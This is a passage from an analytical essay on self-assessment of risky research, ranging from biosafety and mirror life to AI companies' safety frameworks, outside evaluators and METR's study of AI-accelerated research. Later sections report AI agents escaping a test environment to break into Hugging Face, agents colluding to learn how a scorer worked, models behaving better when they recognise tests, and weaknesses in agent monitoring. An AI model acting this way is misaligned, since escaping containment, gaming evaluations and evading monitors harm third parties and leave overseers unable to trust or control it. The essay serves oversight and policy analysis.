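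The missing data were fairly ordinary records of human error and laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, identified human error as the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents or near misses, and apparently didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had. They recommended a no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation set up after a crash in 1974 killed 92 people. The same problem had nearly caused another crash weeks earlier, but only one airline had warned its pilots. Ritterson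 and Casagrande's firm could expect to benefit from more spending on risk research, but the data were in fact missing. Without accident records, neither Fouchier nor his critics could show that the other side was wrong.

NIH resumed funding in 2017. Federal officials now had to weigh each proposal's risks and benefits, but they did so out of public view. Daniel Rozell, who writes about science policy, wondered whether the exercise had been a "fig leaf" for a decision already made. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House science office wrote a stricter policy. The order allowed 120 days, but the deadline passed that September without a new policy.

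### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and it is probably at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create a mirror organism without strong new evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Another, John Glass, had helped to build a bacterium with a synthetic genome. The group also included immunologists, plant scientists and evolutionary biologists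 who had never tried to make synthetic life.

They argued that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, because living things recognise and digest one another largely by molecular shape. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it for the same reason. Some nutrients are identical in mirror form, so it might still find enough to eat. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it. They also doubted that built-in safeguards would be reliable enough.

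Every step of this is uncertain. A mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, or immune systems might cope better than the authors feared. Settling the matter by experiment would require making something close to the organism. The authors therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, as the Drell panel had done for warheads.

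Critics also worried about the effect on useful related research. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because enzymes break them down slowly, and the scientists who issued the warning wanted work on them to continue. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a distant danger should not hold back this work. He has a stake in the answer, but it is hard to decide where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would help to produce such drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, scientists discussed where to set the limit, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells.

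Adamala's decision disproves the claim that builders always favour building, as Berg's had fifty years earlier. A builder's alarm can also be stronger evidence than an outsider's, since people who already fear a technology seldom choose to build it. But neither Adamala nor Berg had to give up much. Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay of months, and Adamala could go on making ordinary synthetic cells. No company sold mirror bacteria, and no government was racing to get them. Fouchier, by contrast, was defending a decade-old line of research. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but builders may find it easier to stop early, while they still have other work to turn to.

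The mirror life warning also required expertise from outside synthetic biology. Synthetic biologists could judge how soon someone might make a mirror bacterium, but they had to ask immunologists and ecologists what it would do if it escaped.

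## AI developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all judge the dangers of their own frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Assessing a new model requires access to it, which only the company that trained it may have for months. Immunologists, by contrast, could assess mirror bacteria without entering a synthetic biologist's laboratory, because they already knew how immune systems recognise microbes.

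### What outsiders know and what only the companies know

Developers train a model instead of writing the rules it follows. They adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further by rewarding the model for completing tasks. Many people outside the leading companies understand this process, because researchers have published most of the basic methods and universities train smaller models of their own. Some companies also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, examine and retrain. The best of these are usually some months behind the best closed models. Far more contributory expertise therefore exists outside the AI companies than existed outside the Manhattan Project in 1945.

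Outsiders mostly lack access to the models and internal information that AI developers have. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when it agreed to let four outside organisations study its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these evaluators may see source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and saved copies of models from different stages of training, and may talk to the staff responsible.

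| Question | What the developer can consult | What an outsider can consult |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the newest model? | The model, before release and with its safeguards off | The public version, after release |
| Why does it behave as it does? | Its weights, training data and saved copies | Published research and older open-weight models |
| How does it behave in long use? | Records of staff using it for real work | Users' reports and experiments |
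| How often has it gone wrong? | Logs of tests and internal use | Incidents that the company or a victim discloses |

Secrecy was much stricter in the Manhattan Project than it is at AI companies. A scientist who discussed the bomb in public risked prison, while AI companies sell their product to millions of people and their researchers regularly move to rivals or universities. But the US government owned the bomb's secrets, so it could later show them to a second laboratory or to a panel like Drell's, whereas an AI company's secrets belong to the company. Rival developers have the skill to check one another, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but the public could already use those models.

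Outside experts also tend to come from the AI industry. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before helping the British government with AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary knowledge will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* includes the interview.

### Testing without an upper limit

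No theory of AI puts an upper limit on the danger, as the size of the nitrogen nucleus did in the atmospheric calculation. AI researchers can predict fairly well how much a model's average error in predicting text will fall when they train it with more data and computing power, but they can't deduce from this which abilities the model will gain or what it will do with them. Developers therefore rely on testing models, monitoring them in use, and arguing from the results.

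A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't easily show that a model lacks one, because testers may have missed the instructions or tools that would bring it out. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas arguing that a model is safe because its abilities are limited requires an upper bound.

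Tests of behaviour have a similar limitation. Suppose a company tests a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. The true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, by the rule of thumb that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. If customers give the model a million tasks, it could misbehave a thousand times. Even this estimate assumes that real tasks resemble the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which researchers obtained them.

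Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, while a dangerous one passes only 10 per cent of the time. A pass then favours safety by a ratio of 10. If the dangerous model recognises half of such tests and behaves well in those, it passes

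0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 55 per cent of the time

and the ratio falls to about 1.8. If it recognises every test, a pass is worthless as evidence.

Some testing is still useful despite Selsam's warning. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task. He works outside the companies, so he is not defending his own product.

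OpenAI has looked for a simpler measure on which to base limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

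perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Companies could agree on a perplexity limit in advance, but perplexity measures danger only indirectly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. The scores OpenAI published also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and anyone enforcing a limit based on them would have to take the company's word.

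In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses rewards, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants these documents eventually to become "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. It warned that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps fail, and still missed important ways for a reactor to go wrong. Someone writing a safety case for a model more capable than any before it has no failure record for that model.

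### How a company assesses its own model

Most leading AI developers now publish a safety policy with thresholds for dangerous abilities, test each model against them, decide whether to release it, and report the main results in a system card. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the policies typically include set times for testing, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting development. System cards often give little detail about how the company got its results. California and the European Union now have legal requirements covering part of this work, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance document explaining how its practices meet them.

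OpenAI's 2025 policy covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

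If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outside evaluators test a model if OpenAI judges that the model needs deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

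OpenAI chooses the threshold, measures the model against it, specifies the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Its policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the rules for judging this don't include a probability. The Drell panel doubted that anyone could confirm that warheads met the one-in-a-million limit for accidents, but outsiders could at least dispute that limit. Without a figure, the public can't know how much doubt a developer will tolerate, which is the question Rudner raised.

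Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different terms for a similar system. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one.

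The policies differ more in what each company will do if rivals are less careful. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one built around published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so adds little to the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards in 2025 partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

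Anthropic's change has a reasonable defence. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes over its customers and staff, the world may be no safer, and a promise the company will break under pressure has little value. Ord similarly argued that American restraint would not have stopped a German test of the atomic bomb. But a pledge to stop is valuable mainly when a company would lose by stopping, and competition creates that risk of loss. The new policy also makes the decision depend on how far ahead the company thinks it is, which outsiders find harder to check than a test result. InfoCom reports that after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still put off training new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said it had made this decision independently of any safety incident.

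### A model rated Critical and a model held back

OpenAI's policy had its hardest test so far in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's own tests and expert assessments could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model called Astra. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this as one of two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first OpenAI had given to any model. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and described the added protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

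The rating clearly had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted those tools and warned that its safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The company began by announcing that it might have bad news, which suggests that it was not trying to hide any.

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was "Critical", although a reader of the 2025 policy might have expected that rating to mean a long halt. The policy permits this, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way on 18 August, when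 the company already suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI was therefore preparing the standard for Critical models at the same time as the first such model. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but the public had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own judgement.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that self-assessment can work. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but held it back because it did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the delay as a case where the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. A Critical rating partly serves as advertising, because it signals to customers and investors that a model is extremely capable, but a company gains little from announcing that its model exceeds its instructions. However, OpenAI was by then under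 investigation over an earlier failure, so the decision doesn't show what the company would have done without outside scrutiny.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It ran them as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that the agents escaped and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later legal complaint. OpenAI said no human had directed the attack and called it a "warning shot".

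Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had the models, the logs and the staff who understood them, but this access could help only if someone looked at the evidence in time, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in first.

The attack also exposed a gap in a system built largely around release decisions. OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before the company had to decide whether to release them. Fouchier's critics had the same worry about influenza, because experiments that measure how dangerous a virus is can also let it escape. The 1946 calculation of whether the atmosphere could ignite carried no such risk.

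OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure in general terms, warning in its 2025 policy that a model able to get past containment and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The policy required safeguards against misbehaviour by models rated High in cybersecurity capability when the company used them internally on a large scale. Outside investigators have since examined what happened.

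A less serious failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also says the company has built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. By November OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring all internal models that use tools, and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of containment.

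OpenAI describes these measures as layers, so that if one fails another can limit the harm. Sandia's engineers used the same reasoning when they gave warheads two safety switches, and it has the same weak point, which is that a single cause can defeat more than one safeguard. A fire could only do this by accident, but a capable model trying to finish a task might look for a way around several layers. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Containment and monitoring could therefore weaken together, at the stage when the company most needs them to fail independently.

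### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety and creating a public nuisance. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that, according to the complaint, some agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level control of critical systems.

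The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran. It would suggest a careful company that keeps good records if the lapses were minor and occurred in ten million runs, but not if they were serious and occurred in ten thousand.

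OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson also denied stonewalling the investigation and said the company had identified no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees and cites an agent that broke into an Australian government website with health statistics in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If that account is right, OpenAI had a warning, though it matters a great deal whether anyone there knew about the break-in at the time.

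The financial penalty may be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation, or $200,000 each if the court counts 80 incidents as 80 violations. The court could count them differently, and the state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit may matter more for the information it uncovers. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Kendall and Ford got much of their best material on reactor cooling in a similar way. But a settlement before trial could keep most of OpenAI's records private.

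Without such pressure, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, says that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Outsiders can partly check this promise because some incidents affect other organisations, as Bravo's ash fell on a fishing boat. But they have no comparable way to learn about a failure that stays inside the company.

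### Employees who disagree

An organization's official assessment may differ from what its staff think, as Feynman found at NASA. In July 2026 a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" let employees of AI companies express their concerns publicly. One OpenAI researcher commented that American companies could probably coordinate with one another, and that he was more afraid that a race with China would push developers into excessive risks. His warning was mainly about incentives, while Selsam's was about whether the company's tests still work, a difference an outsider would miss by counting both simply as "worried employees."

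Other researchers have resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, left the same year and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic.

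People usually believe a warning more readily when the speaker loses by giving it, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a great deal. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about AI in general, because he had worked on AI risks before he joined OpenAI. Many people entered the field because they were already worried, and the founders of several leading companies said they did too. When a field tends to attract worried people, their alarm is weaker evidence than their reassurance would be.

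Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Warnings that a product could threaten civilisation may convince investors that it will be worth a lot of money, and employees, who often own shares, would benefit. This motive explains vague warnings about future power better than it explains Selsam's warning, because a company is unlikely to attract customers by admitting that it may be losing the ability to test its product.

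Both doubts apply less to claims about what employees saw after they joined. Someone who was always worried about AI can still report accurately that a team lacked staff or that managers cut a test short, and others can check such claims against documents. Kokotajlo's and Leike's departures are therefore stronger evidence about how OpenAI was run than about the chance of catastrophe.

Resignations also change the balance of opinion among the people who remain. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried. If half of the worried ones leave, along with a tenth of the others, 15 worried researchers remain among 78. A survey would show the worried share falling from 30 per cent to 19 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind.

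## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Employees can see how an AI company judges its models, but their jobs depend on the company. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let in outside evaluators who did not depend on them for their jobs. In an embedded assessment, these evaluators work inside the company with access meant to be close to an employee's, then publish some of what they learned. The company usually keeps a redaction right, a contract term that lets it remove confidential material from the published version.

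### Visits in the spring and summer

METR, the nonprofit that had compared the companies' safety policies, took part in most of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI spent four weeks helping it study whether the AI agents they use internally might escape their control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

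In March a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving agent to test the software that monitors real agents. The researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring but judged that models at the time would have great difficulty exploiting them, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

A pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after the company realised that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. They could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI told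 them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose redactions on their own. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed any findings. METR and Redwood said they expected later assessments to be more open.

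The two nonprofits also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in itself, and METR published the results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not query the model involved, so they couldn't put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still attacked. Their account of the motive is a reasonable interpretation of the logs, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it by experiment.

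### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's longest assessment, at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that if a model takes over a large share of the coding and experiments, its successor arrives sooner and does even more of the work. This leaves people less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

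Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly that AI is automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

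By the time the threshold was crossed, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its own AI development. Crossing the threshold wouldn't mean that a catastrophe was near, but a company that has not finished this work has a reason to hope that it hasn't crossed the threshold yet.

Anthropic had already assessed the risk from automated research in a February report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey of how its staff worked with its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of estimating the models' effects. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

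The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company sounded less sure, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had at first been sceptical of these reports, was grateful for how much the company disclosed voluntarily.

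METR's task was to look at the evidence behind the rating for automated research. It got most of the data it asked for. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its summary of the list, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- records of computing power and of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models
- headcounts, and which staff had contributed to which advances
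- code output and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, leaving out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information, which it considered too sensitive to share.

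### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. The index makes it possible to compare old and new models even when no single test suits both. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

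METR estimates that the index came to rise 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the index rises in one year by roughly as much as it used to in two.

The interval allows for noise in the data under one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including all developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or the comparison may be uneven, because METR had Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably lacked most of the others'.

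Those unreleased models make a noticeable difference to the estimated pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed its higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. An evaluator limited to public models would have had to estimate the pace from older data, even with the same index and formula.

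METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, though the group as a whole believed the rate had doubled.

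The claim covers only "well-specified tasks," which a program or another model can grade automatically. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. As with any index of this kind, "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and nobody can check that directly.

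The slow-baseline problem matters even more for Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold compares the present rate with the fastest rate the company had sustained, while METR's estimate compares it with the average over a longer period. If the fastest sustained rate was 15 per cent above that average, a present rate of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.65 times the threshold's baseline.

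METR was only partly independent of Anthropic here, because it relied on Anthropic's index and records. An error in how Anthropic built the index would mislead both organisations, so their agreement on the number is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be. METR contributed by varying the analysis and comparing the result with other evidence, with no stake in where the threshold fell.

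### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more of it each year, but the rate of growth had not risen enough to explain the change. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this share was very uncertain. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind it.

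Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and did little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the best unreleased model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

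Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, tried to work out how large the effect on individual researchers would have to be. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. The growth rates of the two factors then add up:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

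Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency had each contributed half of progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. If algorithmic efficiency had contributed two-thirds, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

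Research takes both labour and computers for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She found this surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported.

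That match is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and a small change in how much experiments matter would change it a lot. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power for experiments, a threefold speed-up would require about 5 times the labour instead of 9. The calculation is more useful for showing that large gains for individuals can produce a much smaller gain overall, which answers people who find a 12-fold gain absurd when a company has only doubled its pace.

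METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion. It had changed its view of these limits several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

METR's estimate is somewhat more persuasive because its team changed their view after seeing the data, rather than starting with the same answer. According to thezvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

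### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Between August and November, Anthropic and METR described the speed-up in several documents.

| Document | What the writer concluded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The private version of that report | The best estimate is just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeds 2 |
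| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | The speed-up is at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Progress is about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| METR's review of the August report, 5 November | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already |

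*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

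The measurement is not nearly precise enough to distinguish Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 from its threshold of 2, though Anthropic could reply that the estimate was below the threshold and that it thought the estimate was probably too high. If METR's October estimate is treated as a probability distribution around 1.9 that fits its 95 per cent interval, there is a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic conveyed this sort of uncertainty in its private report but left it out of the public one, although readers needed it to judge how close the company was to its own threshold.

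The public sentence also uses a different comparison from the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The threshold's first condition, as Cotra describes it, compares the present pace with an earlier one. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guessed for October, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would have doubled, mostly because of AI, which would meet the first condition, but it would be only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

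METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about whether those models had set off the early warning. Someone can consistently hold both views, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. That is also why it is useful, so a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the warning threshold loses some of the time the threshold was supposed to provide.

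Cotra went further than METR's review. After reading the public assessment and the policy, she thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October. In its share filing that same week, the company still said it might meet the threshold soon. Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline, since she says METR compared against the previous twelve months, while METR used a period that began in March 2024.

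Anthropic invited METR in, showed it the more candid report, and allowed it to publish its criticism, so the evidence does not suggest that the company deceived its evaluators. If METR had read only the public version, it could still have complained that the argument was thin, as it did in May, but could not have learned that Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the figure was above 2.

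### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

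METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, so seeing it would not have settled everything. But outsiders with the data could have argued for a different interpretation. Without it, they can examine the 1.9, which rests on the index, but they have very little evidence for testing the 80 per cent and almost none for testing whether AI is the main cause.

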